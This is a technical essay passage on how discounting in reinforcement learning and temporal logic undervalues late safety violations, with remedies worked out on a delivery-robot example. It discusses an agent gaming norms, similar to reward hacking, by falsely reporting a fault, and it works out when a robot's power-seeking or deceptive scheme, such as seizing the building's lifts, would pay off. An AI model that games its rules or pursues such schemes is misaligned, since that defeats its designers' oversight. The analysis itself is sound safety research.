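Learned risk estimates can also fail to distinguish a late violation from an unlikely one. *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2024) describes a safety critic, a function that estimates the risk of future violations with its own discount factor. The critic adds the probability of a violation now to a discounted estimate for the next state. If the factor were 0.9, a certain violation 44 steps away would score about the same as a 1% chance of one now.

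### A task and a safety requirement joined by "and"

Suppose the delivery robot can reach the desk at step 10 by a safe route or at step 9 by a shortcut. The shortcut crosses rubble that cracks the battery casing, and the battery leaks acid at step k. The objective is F_η goal ∧ G_η safe. Its value is the smaller of its two parts' values.

The safe route is worth min(0.349, 1) = 0.349. The shortcut is worth min(0.387, 1 − 0.9^k), where k is the step at which the leak occurs. If the leak occurs at step 4, the shortcut is worth 0.344, so the robot takes the safe route, which is worth 0.005 more. If the leak occurs at step 5, 1 − 0.9^k rises to 0.410. The delivery value of 0.387 is then the smaller of the two, so the shortcut is worth 0.387 and the robot takes it. The same is true for every later k.

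This robot is exactly optimal, with no margin involved. A leak at step 5 or later doesn't lower the value at all, so the robot isn't trading a violation against a faster delivery. A third route that also reached the desk at step 9 but left the battery intact would be worth 0.387 too, because the minimum completely masks the violation. The robot would therefore have no reason to prefer that route.

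Slow tasks mask more. If the robot reaches the desk at step n, a violation at step k makes no difference when 1 − 0.9^k is at least 0.9^n:

| Robot reaches the desk at step | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations have no effect from step | 22 | 16 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

For a task that takes 22 steps or more, the safety requirement affects the value only if the violation is immediate. A designer who tests the formula on short tasks might never notice this.

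Threshold model checking doesn't reveal the problem either. With a threshold of 0.35 and a leak at step 5, the shortcut passes, and the safe route fails because its value is 0.349.

Alur and colleagues give the general value of F_λ p ∧ G_λ q as the minimum of λ^n and 1 − λ^m, where p first holds at step n and q first fails at step m. The two terms are equal when n and m are both n* = log_λ 0.5, which is about 6.6 steps for λ = 0.9 and 69 for λ = 0.99. According to the paper, the optimal policy tries to keep q true for the first n* steps and then to reach p as soon as possible. Alur and colleagues present this policy as an illustration of the semantics, not as a warning, and their description is exact only when the agent must give up q to reach p. With λ = 0.9, an agent that can reach p at step 2 while keeping q true has to keep q true until step 16 to get the full value of 0.81.

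### Averages and penalties

With the average operator ⊕, every leak lowers the value, so a robot that can avoid the leak without losing time will do so. Under F_η goal ⊕ G_η safe, the safe route is worth (0.349 + 1)/2 = 0.674 and the shortcut is worth (0.387 + 1 − 0.9^k)/2. The robot therefore still takes the shortcut if 0.9^k is less than the 0.0387 it gains by arriving one step earlier, which happens when k ≥ 31.

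Under this objective, the robot's choice depends on the delay between delivery and leak. If the shortcut saves one step, the robot takes it whenever the leak comes at least 22 steps after the shortcut's delivery, however long the route is. If the shortcut saves five steps, a delay of 9 steps is enough. Giving safety more weight raises the threshold only slowly. With 90% of the weight on safety, the robot takes the shortcut when k is at least 52, and with 99%, when k is at least 75.

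Discounted rewards lead to the same sort of trade. Suppose an action earns 1 now and causes a penalty of 1,000 at step k, with γ = 0.99. The present value of the penalty is 1,000 × 0.99^k, which is below 1 when k is 688 or more, so the agent takes the action if the penalty comes that late. At γ = 0.9, the threshold is step 66. Raising the penalty to a million at γ = 0.99 moves the threshold only to step 1,375. A penalty 10,000 steps away would have to exceed 4 × 10^43 to outweigh the gain of 1.

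Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, work out how large a penalty has to be in general. In their model, an agent that reaches an unsafe state stays there and pays C at every step for ever. They assume that once a violation has become inevitable, it follows within H* steps. An agent that makes the fatal choice can earn at most the highest reward r_max for H* steps before it starts paying. An agent that stays safe earns at least the lowest reward r_min at every step. The safe choice is therefore always better if

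C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a C of 0.11 is enough when H* is 10, but C must be about 1,006 when H* is 688.

Massiani and colleagues find the same exponential growth for a penalty applied only once. They prove that a large enough penalty always exists if there is an upper limit on the time between failure becoming inevitable and failure occurring, and that a larger penalty does no harm in theory. But they warn that the required penalty can be extremely large if the agent is short-sighted compared with the time failure takes, and that in practice a very large penalty can lead to poor exploration or numerical problems.

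*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a thesis on agents that follow norms, recommends a discount factor of 1 for violations in finite MDPs, because a lower factor gives less weight to violations that are distant but inevitable.

### Violations that no plan can avoid

If every path contains a violation, G_η safe has its highest value on the path that delays the violation longest. Suppose a robot's brakes will fail at step 20 if it drives hard and at step 60 if it drives gently. Driving gently raises the value from 0.878 to 0.998. Plain G safe has value 0 in both cases, so it gives the robot no reason to drive gently. Alur and colleagues consider the preference for later failure a desirable property of discounted LTL, and it usually is for a machine that wears out.

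When "safe" is simply true or false, only the first violation affects a plan's value, because later ones always have less weight. A plan with a single violation at step 5 is worth 0.410, while a plan with violations at step 6 and every step thereafter is worth 0.469, so the agent chooses the second. Grading violations by severity only partly fixes this problem. Suppose a minor breach lowers "safe" to 0.8 and a total failure lowers it to 0. A plan with a minor breach at step 5 is then worth 0.882 and one with a total failure at step 21 is worth 0.891, so the agent chooses the plan with the total failure.

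Discounting causes a similar problem when losses grow over time. In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) derive a common rule for decisions about timing in biology, economics and machine learning. For losses, the rule is to postpone as long as the loss grows more slowly than discounting shrinks it. If it always does, the optimal agent postpones forever, which they call "ruinous" and compare to runaway debt. Suppose a spill costs 10 to clean up now and the cost rises by 10% per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, each step of delay multiplies the discounted cost by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. The robot therefore never cleans up, and after 50 steps the undiscounted cost is 1,174.

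Discounting favors later penalties, but people often choose a larger penalty sooner to get it over with. Tannira and Bettencourt explain this by dread, the distress people feel while a loss lies ahead. If dread builds up faster than discounting shrinks the loss, taking the loss immediately is optimal. An agent that maximizes the value of a discounted formula has no dread term in its objective unless a designer adds one.

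An unavoidable violation can also prevent the agent from ever doing its task. Suppose the robot can deliver only by crossing a forbidden area, and its objective is F goal ∧ G_η safe, with no discount on the delivery. A path that delivers and commits its first violation at step k has value 1 − 0.9^k, so waiting one more step always increases the value. A path that never delivers has value 0, so no best plan exists. A planner that accepts any plan within 0.01 of the upper limit of 1 would put off the crossing until at least step 44. If it replanned at every step, each plan would begin with more waiting, and the robot would never deliver.

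### Whether replanning cures the neglect

One possible reply to the cases above is that real agents rarely commit to one plan for ever. A violation 50 steps away hardly matters to the agent today, but in 40 steps it will be only 10 steps away, with a discounted penalty of 0.349, and the agent can deal with it then. Thomas and colleagues start from a similar premise, that in practice an agent needs to predict only relatively few steps ahead to avoid violations.

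The reply works well when the robot accepts any plan whose value is within a margin ε of the optimum. With ε = 0.01, a plan with a violation at step 50 is acceptable at the start. At step 7, the violation is 43 steps away and lowers the plan's value by 0.0108. If the robot can still avoid the violation without losing value elsewhere, a plan that includes it is no longer acceptable.

Replanning can also undo the masking. Suppose the robot takes the shortcut, reaches the desk at step 9 and can still have its battery replaced before a leak at step 30. If it now evaluates F_η goal ∧ G_η safe from its current state, the first part is worth 1 because it is already at the desk. The leak would lower the second part to 0.891, and the first part no longer masks this, so the robot gets the battery replaced.

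During the task, however, replanning can leave the robot stuck. Suppose the violation consists of entering a restricted room on the shortcut, five steps from the start. The robot sets off along the shortcut as before, since 0.387 is more than 0.349. One step later it is eight steps from the desk and four from the room. Its options are now:

| Plan from the new position | F_η goal | G_η safe | Value |
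|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0.430 | 0.344 | 0.344 |
| Pause for one step, then carry on | 0.387 | 0.410 | 0.387 |
| Go back and take the safe route | 0.314 | 1 | 0.314 |

The robot pauses. At the next step it is in the same place with the same options, so it pauses again and never reaches the desk. If it kept scoring whole paths from the original start, it wouldn't get stuck, but it would enter the room as planned.

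Exponential discounting keeps an agent's plans stable when its objective is a sum of rewards, but not always when its objective is the conjunction of F_η goal and G_η safe. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) characterizes the ways of discounting a sum of rewards that never give an agent a reason to change its plan. If the weight on a reward depends only on its delay, exponential discounting is the only one. Each step of waiting multiplies the value of all future rewards by the same number, so the ranking of plans stays the same. In the conjunction, F_η goal grows as the robot approaches the desk while G_η safe shrinks as it approaches the room, so the ranking can change.

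Under geometric discounting, an agent's preferences between plans stay the same as time passes. An agent that exactly maximizes a discounted sum of rewards therefore gains nothing from replanning, because it would arrive at the same plan. If a penalty of 1,000 at step 700 wasn't worth avoiding at the start, the agent knowingly accepted it in exchange for the gain. If the agent could keep the gain and still avoid the penalty later by giving up little enough reward, the original plan already included doing so.

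Under other kinds of discounting, replanning can even make an agent drop a safe plan. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) describes the human version, called choice reversal, in which a person plans to accept a small penalty to avoid a big one later, but changes their mind as the small one approaches. With the weight 1/(i+1), an agent can drop a precaution just as the delivery robot gave up waiting for its full load. Suppose the precaution lowers the agent's reward by 0.2 and prevents a loss of 1 nine steps later. Twenty steps beforehand, the discounted values are 0.2/21 = 0.010 for the precaution and 1/30 = 0.033 for the loss, so the agent plans to take the precaution. When the time comes, the values are 0.2 and 0.1, so the agent skips it. With 0.9^i, the ratio between the two stays at 0.2 to 0.387, so the agent takes the precaution.

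Lattimore and Hutter give an extreme example of an agent that always looks exactly two steps ahead. It can collect a reward at any time, and the reward grows the longer it waits, from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. At every step the agent plans to collect on the next one, so it never collects anything. A geometric agent with γ = 0.9 waits for the 3/4 and collects it. They add that serious problems of this kind seem rare in game-playing programs, which often search to a fixed depth, presumably because most games don't have such a reward structure.

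### Choices that can't be undone

Replanning does not help if an early choice has already made the violation inevitable. Suppose the rubble cracks the battery at step 1, nobody can repair it, and it will leak at step 50. With a margin of 0.01, the robot can accept this route at the start because the leak lowers the plan's discounted value by only 0.005. By step 7 the loss exceeds the margin, but every available plan now includes the leak. The best achievable value has fallen along with the value of the robot's own plan, so that plan still counts as near-optimal.

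Thomas and colleagues call a state irrecoverable if it isn't itself a violation but leads to one whatever the agent does. Their example is a car that hasn't hit a pedestrian yet but is approaching too fast to stop. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021), which treats such states as a major challenge for safe reinforcement learning, defines them in nearly the same way. A state is viable if some policy stays safe from there forever, and irrecoverable if it looks safe but isn't viable. An agent therefore can't stay safe just by avoiding unsafe states one step at a time. It also has to avoid irrecoverable states, and an engineer who can list every unsafe state may not have a list of the irrecoverable ones.

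Whether replanning is enough therefore depends on how many steps separate the last chance to avoid the violation from the violation itself. With λ = 0.9, a margin of 0.01 and a way out that sacrifices nothing, replanning at every step prevents the violation if the gap is at most 43 steps. If the gap is longer, the agent may let the last chance pass. For a car, the gap is set by its stopping time, which is short. For a battery that leaks slowly, the gap may be thousands of steps.

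Thomas and colleagues need their limit H* for the same reason. It rules out states that lead inevitably to a violation but can take arbitrarily long to reach it. *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* likewise assumes that a violation follows soon after the agent enters an irrecoverable state. In a finite deterministic model some limit always exists, because a path that stayed safe for more steps than there are safe states would visit one of them twice, and the agent could then stay safe by repeating that loop forever. But the limit can be as large as the number of safe states, and a model with a 10,000-step countdown to a leak has at least 10,000 of them.

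Thomas and colleagues trained simulated walking and running robots, which fit their assumption because a robot that has lost its balance hits the ground quickly. A violation was a fall or, for one of the robots, the head touching the ground. Their algorithm looked 10 steps ahead with γ = 0.99. It performed comparably to several methods that don't learn a model of the environment and caused far fewer violations. These results support short lookahead against fast failures but provide no evidence about slow ones.

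Massiani and colleagues make the theoretical point that a planner needs a further condition to guarantee safety if it enforces constraints only over a limited horizon. This condition is typically a requirement on the state at the end of that horizon.

### Discounting as a model of uncertainty

All of this assumes that the late violation will happen. The chance that it won't is the best argument for De Alfaro and colleagues' view that remote bugs are less troubling. Both Lattimore and Hutter's paper and *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) say that γ can be read as a constant chance of survival. Tannira and Bettencourt go furthest in defending discounting this way. They regard the risk of never collecting a reward as the most important source of discounting, and argue that favoring the present is a rational response to high risk.

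This argument can justify accepting some late violations, but it doesn't justify the masking. Suppose the robot has a 10% chance of breaking down at each step and can't cause a violation once it has broken down. If the leak comes at step k, after delivery, the shortcut succeeds when the robot is still running at step 9 but not at step k, which has probability 0.387 − 0.9^k. The safe route succeeds with probability 0.349, so the shortcut is better for k ≥ 31, the same threshold as with the average operator. If the leak comes before delivery, the shortcut can't succeed, yet it scores higher than the safe route under the conjunction F_η goal ∧ G_η safe from k = 5. This happens because the conjunction takes the minimum of the two discounted values, which isn't the probability that the robot both delivers and stays safe.

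The discount factor can also differ greatly from what the actual risk would justify. If the chance of a breakdown is one in a thousand per step, the robot is still running at step 50 with probability 0.95, but a discount factor of 0.9 gives that step a weight of only 0.9^50, or 0.005. With a factor of 0.999, the conjunction wouldn't favor the shortcut until k = 4,608. Tannira and Bettencourt observe that reinforcement learning researchers mostly choose the factor for computational convenience. They also report that the risk of death alone predicts discount rates 10 to 100 times smaller than those observed in humans and animals.

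A more basic limit is that a breakdown cancels only violations that need a working agent. A robot that breaks down at step 20 can't enter a restricted room at step 50, but if its battery is cracked, the battery still leaks at step 50. The only uncertainty that should reduce the weight of the leak is the chance that someone removes the battery first.

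## Keeping safety requirements from being discounted away

The most direct way to keep the delivery robot off the shortcut is to discount the task but not the safety requirement. In the logic of Almagor and colleagues, the objective becomes G safe ∧ F_η goal. With η(i) = 0.9^i, the safe route still has value 0.349. The battery leaks on the shortcut, so G safe and the whole conjunction have value 0 no matter when the leak occurs. A third route that reached the desk at step 9 with the battery intact would have value 0.387, so the objective now ranks it above the shortcut.

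### Undiscounted safety with a discounted task

In a finite graph, a planner can handle the two parts of this formula separately. It first deletes every state in which a violation occurs, then repeatedly deletes states with no remaining successors until there are no more to delete. The robot can stay safe forever from exactly the states that remain, so the planner looks for the quickest route to the desk among them. On the shortcut, the deletion works back from the leak to the rubble and stops there, because the robot can still choose the safe route before it reaches the rubble. The planner finds the leak whether it is 10 or 10,000 steps away, though the more distant leak takes more rounds to trace.

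The best plan under this formula is the safe path that arrives earliest, whatever the discounting function. The ranking of plans doesn't change as the robot moves, so replanning can't keep it waiting outside a restricted room forever, as it could when both parts were discounted.

An unsafe plan can still fall within the margin if the task is slow. Suppose the quickest safe route takes 44 steps and so has a value of 0.0097. A plan that causes a violation has a value of 0, which is within a margin of 0.01. The designer can prevent this with the operator ▼, which raises the lowest value a formula can take. In G safe ∧ ▼_{0.5} F_η goal, every safe path has a value of at least 0.5, while unsafe paths have a value of 0. But ▼_{0.5} also halves the differences between safe paths, so later deliveries fall within the same margin. In this example, even never leaving the depot is within the margin,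 with a value of 0.5 against 0.505 for the delivery.

When outcomes depend on chance, the formula still lets the robot trade risk for speed. Suppose the rubble cracks the battery with probability p. The shortcut's expected value is then 0.387 × (1 − p), which exceeds the longer route's 0.349 whenever p is below 0.1. The robot therefore accepts up to a 10% risk of a leak to arrive one step sooner. A designer who wants a stricter limit must separately constrain the probability of G safe.

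Another cost appears when no safe path exists, as with the failing brakes, because every plan then has value 0. A robot that has already crossed the rubble has no reason to deliver its load or to avoid a second violation. A fallback clause restores some of the lost preferences:

(G safe ∧ ▼_{0.5} F_η goal) ∨ ∇_{0.4} G_η safe

Here ∇_{0.4} multiplies the value of G_η safe by 0.4. Safe paths are worth at least 0.5 and unsafe paths less than 0.4, so with any margin below 0.1, the robot will not choose a violation while a safe path exists. If brake failure is unavoidable, a failure at step 60 is worth 0.399 and one at step 20 is worth 0.351, so the robot drives gently. The formula still does not count violations after the first, and the delivery does not affect the value once a violation is inevitable.

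### Tasks that an agent can put off forever

Keeping the discount on the task also stops the agent from putting the task off. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (Sharpless et al., 2026) shows what can happen without the discount. Its counterexample has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, also called 0 and 1. Each action takes the system to the state of the same name. The task is to reach state 1 eventually.

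The system starts in state 0. Action 1 completes the task immediately, for a score of 1. Action 0 leaves the system in state 0, where the task is still achievable, so the best score that can follow action 0 is also 1. An agent that picks any action with the highest achievable score may therefore pick action 0. It faces the same tie at every step, so it may keep picking action 0 forever and never complete the task, even though its estimates are always correct.

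With a discounted "eventually" and a factor of 0.9, action 1 is worth 0.9 and action 0 at most 0.81, so the tie disappears. This protects the delivery in G safe ∧ F_η goal. But if the designer adds an undiscounted requirement, such as F charged, a robot that chooses one action at a time can put off charging forever. A planner that fixes a whole path in advance avoids this problem because its path must include charging.

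So and colleagues repair the undiscounted case with a timer:

1. Add to the state a timer that counts down by one at each step, and require the agent to finish the task before the timer drops below zero.
2. Find the shortest starting time that still allows the best achievable score.
3. At each step, choose the action with the highest achievable score given the time left.

In the counterexample, the shortest sufficient time is one step. If the agent spends that step on action 0, the timer reaches zero in the wrong state, so action 1 is now the only best choice. The resulting policy is optimal, as So and colleagues prove. They also prove optimality for a version that, when the goal is a simple proposition, needs no running timer because it recalculates the shortest sufficient time from the current state.

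The proof assumes that the scores of the basic statements come from a finite set, which holds if each statement is either true or false. The drawback is that an algorithm has to solve the problem for a series of time limits until the value stops improving. For tasks that recur, such as visiting two places again and again, the agent does the tasks in a fixed order and repeats the cycle. The method covers many formulas, but it can't handle, for example, a requirement that at every step either one condition holds or two further events follow in order.

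A plain safety requirement needs no timer. For G safe, So and colleagues prove that choosing the action with the highest achievable score at each step is already optimal.

Deferral can return when engineers use such values to filter another controller's actions. The filter of So and colleagues allows an action if the agent can still satisfy the formula afterwards, and otherwise substitutes a better action. For G safe, this stops the robot at the edge of the rubble. For an undiscounted "eventually", the filter guarantees only that the task stays possible, so it lets a controller delay forever. So and colleagues prove that the filter ensures the formula is satisfied if every "until" and "eventually" in it has a deadline.

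In another test of the filter, a small drone's own controller only steered it toward a worksite. The drone crashed or got trapped when it had no filter or a filter for safety alone, but it completed its tasks with the filter for the full specification. The guarantee doesn't cover one part of that specification, which required the drone to keep returning to two places forever, with no deadline.

### Ranking safety above the task

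A lexicographic ranking orders policies by safety first and uses task value only to break ties. For each action, the agent estimates the expected number of violations that will follow, with late violations counting as much as early ones, and the discounted value of the task. Among the actions with the fewest expected violations, it picks the one with the highest task value. The shortcut leads to one violation and the safe route to none, so the robot takes the safe route however late the leak comes and however much time the shortcut saves.

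Alcaraz's thesis recommends leaving violations undiscounted in finite MDPs. It builds on an earlier agent by Neufeld that optimises its reward while giving priority to complying with norms. The thesis's pipeline includes a rule called δ-lexicographic selection. A symbolic reasoning engine decides whether a norm applies in the current situation, and the agent learns by reinforcement learning.

Ranking avoids two weaknesses of G safe ∧ F_η goal. If the rubble cracks the battery with probability 0.05, the conjunction favours the shortcut, 0.368 to 0.349, but the ranking favours the safe route because it has zero expected violations, compared with 0.05 for the shortcut. If some violations are unavoidable, the ranking still favours plans with fewer of them. It doesn't favour later violations over earlier ones, so the two ways of driving with failing brakes tie at one violation each. The designer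 can break this tie by adding G_η safe as a criterion between the violation count and the task.

The main drawback of a strict ranking is that a tiny difference in safety outweighs any difference in task performance. If every delivery carries a one-in-a-billion chance of a spill, the robot stays in the depot forever, because staying idle violates no safety requirement. Estimates that an agent learns from experience also contain errors, and under a strict ranking those errors can determine which of several equally safe actions the agent chooses.

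A tolerance helps with both problems. The agent can treat actions as tied if their expected numbers of violations are within, say, 0.01 of the lowest. But if it applies this tolerance at each of 50 steps, the expected number of violations can rise by as much as 0.5. Limiting the expected violations of the whole policy avoids this accumulation but is harder to enforce one action at a time.

Undiscounted counts of safety violations, like undiscounted sums of rewards, can be infinite and then can't rank policies. This happens if a robot makes deliveries forever and has a fixed minimum chance of a spill on every trip. The designer has to compare violations per step or per trip instead.

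The ranking also depends on what counts as a violation. Alcaraz studies "norm avoidance", in which an agent games the norms in a way that resembles reward hacking. The thesis's experiments vary whether the agent or an outside source defeats the norm, so that it no longer applies. Suppose the rule against leaks exempts batteries that the robot has reported as faulty. The robot could report its battery and then take the shortcut with a violation count of zero.

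### Using only the sign of a discounted value

Even a very late violation keeps some weight, so a designer can ignore the size of a discounted value and check only whether it is positive.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) uses a "safe-arrival value". This value is defined using a base set, a small region in which a simple controller provably keeps the system safe forever. For a discount factor β between 0 and 1, the value is β^N if the system reaches the base set at step N without first entering an unsafe state, and 0 otherwise. In discounted LTL, this is the value of the formula safe U_η base with η(i) = β^i.

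Discounting leaves the sign of the value intact. The value is a sum with one term per step, and the term for step k is β^k if the system first enters the base set at step k after a safe journey, and 0 otherwise. A path that arrives safely at step N therefore has value β^N, which is positive for every β, and any other path has value 0. From a given state, the best achievable value is β^d, where d is the smallest number of steps in which the system can arrive safely.

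For the delivery robot, the base set should be "at the desk with an intact battery". The safe route is then worth 0.349 and the shortcut 0. If the designer defines the base set as "at the desk", a leak after step 9 no longer counts and the shortcut is worth 0.387. With this method, safety therefore depends partly on the choice of base set, and someone has to prove that the system can stay safe within that set.

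A positive value guarantees safe arrival only if the model and the policy are deterministic. Otherwise, the value is the expectation of β^N with unsafe paths counted as zero, so it is positive whenever safe arrival is possible. On the robot's original map, with the upright load at the desk as the base set, the ramp and the corridor tie at 0.729 when β = 0.9, just as they did under discounted rewards. The ramp has a 10% risk of a spill, which can't be inferred from the sign or size of its value.

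Long routes also require very precise value estimates. With β = 0.9, safe arrival at step 100 has a discounted value of about 0.00003, and a neural network's estimate can easily be too imprecise to distinguish this from 0.

Yun and colleagues use the learned value to train a backup policy that brings the system back to the base set, but their guarantee doesn't depend on that value. A second policy learns the task, and a projection layer replaces each of its actions with the nearest one that keeps a safe return possible. This layer keeps the system safe whatever the task policy has learned, provided that the system starts where the backup policy works and the model of its dynamics is accurate. On the shortcut, the layer would stop the robot before the rubble, because no backup policy can restore the battery.

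In experiments by Yun and colleagues, a simulated quadrotor was assigned a loop that went above a ceiling it was forbidden to cross. With the layer, it stayed below the ceiling in all 10,000 test episodes. When they removed the layer after training, no episode was safe. When they added the layer only after training, every episode was safe, but the tracking error was 41–45% higher.

Hamilton–Jacobi analysis, a method from control theory, applies the same idea to continuous motion and allows for disturbances. In *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability*, Li, Gong and Herbert (2025) use one function that is negative inside the target and another that is negative inside the permitted region. They multiply both by e^(−γt), where t is time and γ is a discount rate, so a larger γ here means heavier discounting. Because this factor is always positive, it doesn't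 change the sign of either function. They prove that, for any positive γ, the resulting value is negative in exactly the states from which the controller can reach the target safely under the worst possible disturbance.

This worst-case treatment gives the sign a clear meaning even when the environment is unpredictable. The proof requires the target and the permitted region to exclude their boundaries. Li and colleagues also point out that the result guarantees nothing after the system reaches the target, so ruling out a leak after delivery needs a further requirement here too. They add one by requiring the system to settle in a part of the target where it can remain. For the simpler problem of reaching a target, *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) reports a numerical test in which the discounted and undiscounted boundaries were "well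 aligned".

Other discounted safety values can change sign. The usual reason for adding a discount, as *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, is that the undiscounted safety calculation isn't a contraction, so repeating it need not converge to the right answer. *λ-Reachability* (2026) gives a widely used discounted equation, due to Fisac and colleagues:

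V(x) = (1 − γ)·ℓ(x) + γ·max{ℓ(x), V(x′)}

Here x′ is the next state, γ is again a factor between 0 and 1, and ℓ is positive in unsafe states and negative in safe ones. Suppose ℓ is −1 until the battery leaks and 1 from then on. The equation then gives V = 2γ^k − 1 at k steps before the leak. With γ = 0.9, this is negative when k is 7 or more, so the equation classifies the robot as safe until six steps before the leak. With γ = 0.99, it does so until 68 steps before. The equation gives the correct undiscounted value only in the limit as γ approaches 1. A designer should therefore check which discounted equation the software uses before relying on the sign of V.

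### Raising the discount factor

If an objective is a sum of discounted rewards, a designer can raise the discount factor γ until the optimal policy stops changing. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has a policy that is optimal for all discount factors from some level up to, but not including, 1. Such a policy is called Blackwell optimal.

A finite MDP has only finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, and the value of each is a ratio of two polynomials in the discount factor γ. Two such functions either agree everywhere or cross at finitely many points, so the ranking of policies is fixed for all γ above the last crossing.

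Suppose the delivery robot receives 1 on reaching the desk and −1 when the battery leaks. The safe route is worth γ^10 and the shortcut γ^9 − γ^k, where k is the step of the leak. The safe route becomes the better one at roughly these discount factors:

| Leak at step | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route is better above γ ≈ | 0.964 | 0.9947 | 0.9993 |

The required discount factor depends on the longest delay that matters, which the designer often doesn't know. Trial and error can mislead. With a leak at step 10,000, the robot takes the shortcut at γ = 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. An engineer who tried these three values would see no change and might conclude that raising γ further wouldn't change the policy.

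A higher discount factor also slows the calculation. Value iteration, which repeatedly updates the state values, takes up to 66 rounds to shrink an error to a thousandth of its size at γ = 0.9, and up to almost 10,000 at γ = 0.9993.

Even a Blackwell-optimal policy can violate a safety requirement. Suppose an action causes a single violation with a penalty of 1,000 and raises the agent's reward by 0.01 at every step from then on. With a discount factor of γ, the total gain is 0.01/(1 − γ), which is 1 at γ = 0.99 but more than 1,000 once γ is above 0.99999. Raising γ makes the violation more attractive because it gives more weight to the later rewards. The method is safest when the task ends and the penalty is larger than anything the agent could gain from a violation.

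### Sizing a penalty for the longest delay

A designer who has to keep a lower discount factor can increase the penalty instead. Thomas and colleagues' formula is for a penalty that the agent pays at every step after a violation. For a single penalty P, suppose that a violation follows at most H steps after the choice that causes it, and that all other rewards lie between r_min and r_max. The unsafe choice can increase the agent's discounted reward by at most (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ), and the penalty takes away at least P·γ^H. The safe choice is therefore always better if

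P > (r_max − r_min) / ((1 − γ)·γ^H)

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the penalty P has to exceed 111 for a delay of 10 steps, 273 for 100 steps and 2.3 million for 1,000 steps. The required penalty is smallest when γ = H/(H + 1). For a delay of 1,000 steps, this means raising γ to about 0.999, which reduces the required penalty from 2.3 million to about 2,720.

If the designer knows the largest gain g that a violation can bring, the condition becomes P > g/γ^H. At γ = 0.9 the shortcut gains the robot only 0.0387, so a penalty of 8 deters it for leaks up to step 50. The guarantee doesn't cover leaks that come after the stated maximum delay. If the leak comes at step 60, the discounted penalty is only 0.014 at the start, and the robot takes the shortcut.

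The penalty must be larger still if the leak is uncertain. If the shortcut causes a leak with probability 0.01, the penalty must be 100 times as large as it would be for a certain leak, and no finite penalty deters the robot from every risk, however small. The designer can avoid the effect of the delay by imposing the penalty when the robot crosses the rubble instead of when the battery leaks, but this requires knowing in advance which choices make a violation inevitable.

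Yun and colleagues compared low and high penalties on two simulated tasks. In the first, a wheeled vehicle had to stay in its lane while following a winding path that sometimes left the lane. The second was the quadrotor's loop.

| Method | Vehicle: safe episodes | Vehicle: sideways error | Quadrotor: safe episodes | Quadrotor: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
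| High penalty | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Projection layer with learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

The high penalty made both systems much safer but doubled the vehicle's sideways error. Part of that error was unavoidable because the path itself left the lane, but the projection layer achieved the same safety with half the error. In both tasks a violation follows soon after a bad action, so the results don't show how well a high penalty works when the delay is long.

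### Choosing a remedy

| Situation | Suitable remedy | What the designer must still check |
|---|---|---|
| The model is finite and deterministic, and a safe path exists | Leave safety undiscounted and discount the task | The margin is smaller than the gap between safe and unsafe paths, and every undiscounted task has a deadline or timer |
| Some violations are unavoidable, or safety must not be traded for speed | Rank safety above the task | Violation counts are finite, and the tolerance is large enough for the agent to act at all |
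| The dynamics are known and deterministic, and the agent can reach a region where it can stay safe | Use only the sign of a discounted value | The region is safe forever, the discounted equation preserves signs, and the calculation is precise enough |
| The objective is a sum of rewards in a finite MDP, and the task ends | Raise the discount factor | The factor is high enough for the longest delay, and the penalty exceeds any possible gain |
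| The software accepts only discounted rewards, and the longest delay is known | Size the penalty for that delay | The limit on the delay is correct, and the penalty allows for violations that are unlikely |

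## Discounting and time limits as bounds on what an agent plans for

Some AI safety researchers see a use for an agent's neglect of the distant future, which the remedies described so far are meant to correct. An agent usually has to give something up before it benefits from gathering resources or influence, so it has less reason to start if it cares little about the future. The essay *Can time preferences make AI safe?* applies this reasoning to deception. It argues that an AI that deceives people sacrifices utility now and in the near future for a larger amount later, and that more time gives it more ways to deceive.

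### What a long scheme has to earn

Suppose the delivery robot receives a reward of 1 per step from deliveries. It could instead spend 100 steps taking control of the building's lifts, with no reward during that time, and then receive m per step forever. Deliveries alone have a discounted value of 1/(1 − γ) and the scheme has a discounted value of γ^100·m/(1 − γ), so the scheme is better only if m exceeds 1/γ^100. This threshold is about 37,600 at γ = 0.9 but only 2.7 at γ = 0.99. A designer who raises γ so that the robot gives more weight to a late battery leak also makes long schemes far more attractive.

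These figures assume that the robot gives up all its income during the scheme. If it gives up only 1%, the scheme has to multiply its later income by about 380 at γ = 0.9, but an increase of 1.7% is enough at γ = 0.99. If it gives up nothing, any gain is enough for every γ above 0. Discounting therefore deters schemes much less effectively when they require little loss of income, and a more capable agent will probably find ways to lose less.

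Discounting may also fail to stop a scheme whose returns compound. If the robot's resources grow by 2% per step while it saves them, each step of saving at γ = 0.99 multiplies their discounted value by 1.02 × 0.99, or about 1.01, so the robot does better the longer it saves. The break-even growth rate is about 1% per step at γ = 0.99 and 11% at γ = 0.9. The length of a step matters as much as γ, because plenty of investments grow by 11% in a good year but hardly anything grows by 11% in a day.

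How far ahead an agent plans also depends on the shape of its discount. For a reward at step 1,000 to count as much as one now, it has to be 1,001 times as large under the weight 1/(i+1), and more than 10^45 times as large under 0.9^i. Unlike an agent that discounts exponentially, an agent with the weight 1/(i+1) also has a reason to rewrite itself. Its plans can reverse as rewards come closer, so by its present standards it gains from making its future self more patient, which would remove the bound.

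### Power-seeking and the discount factor

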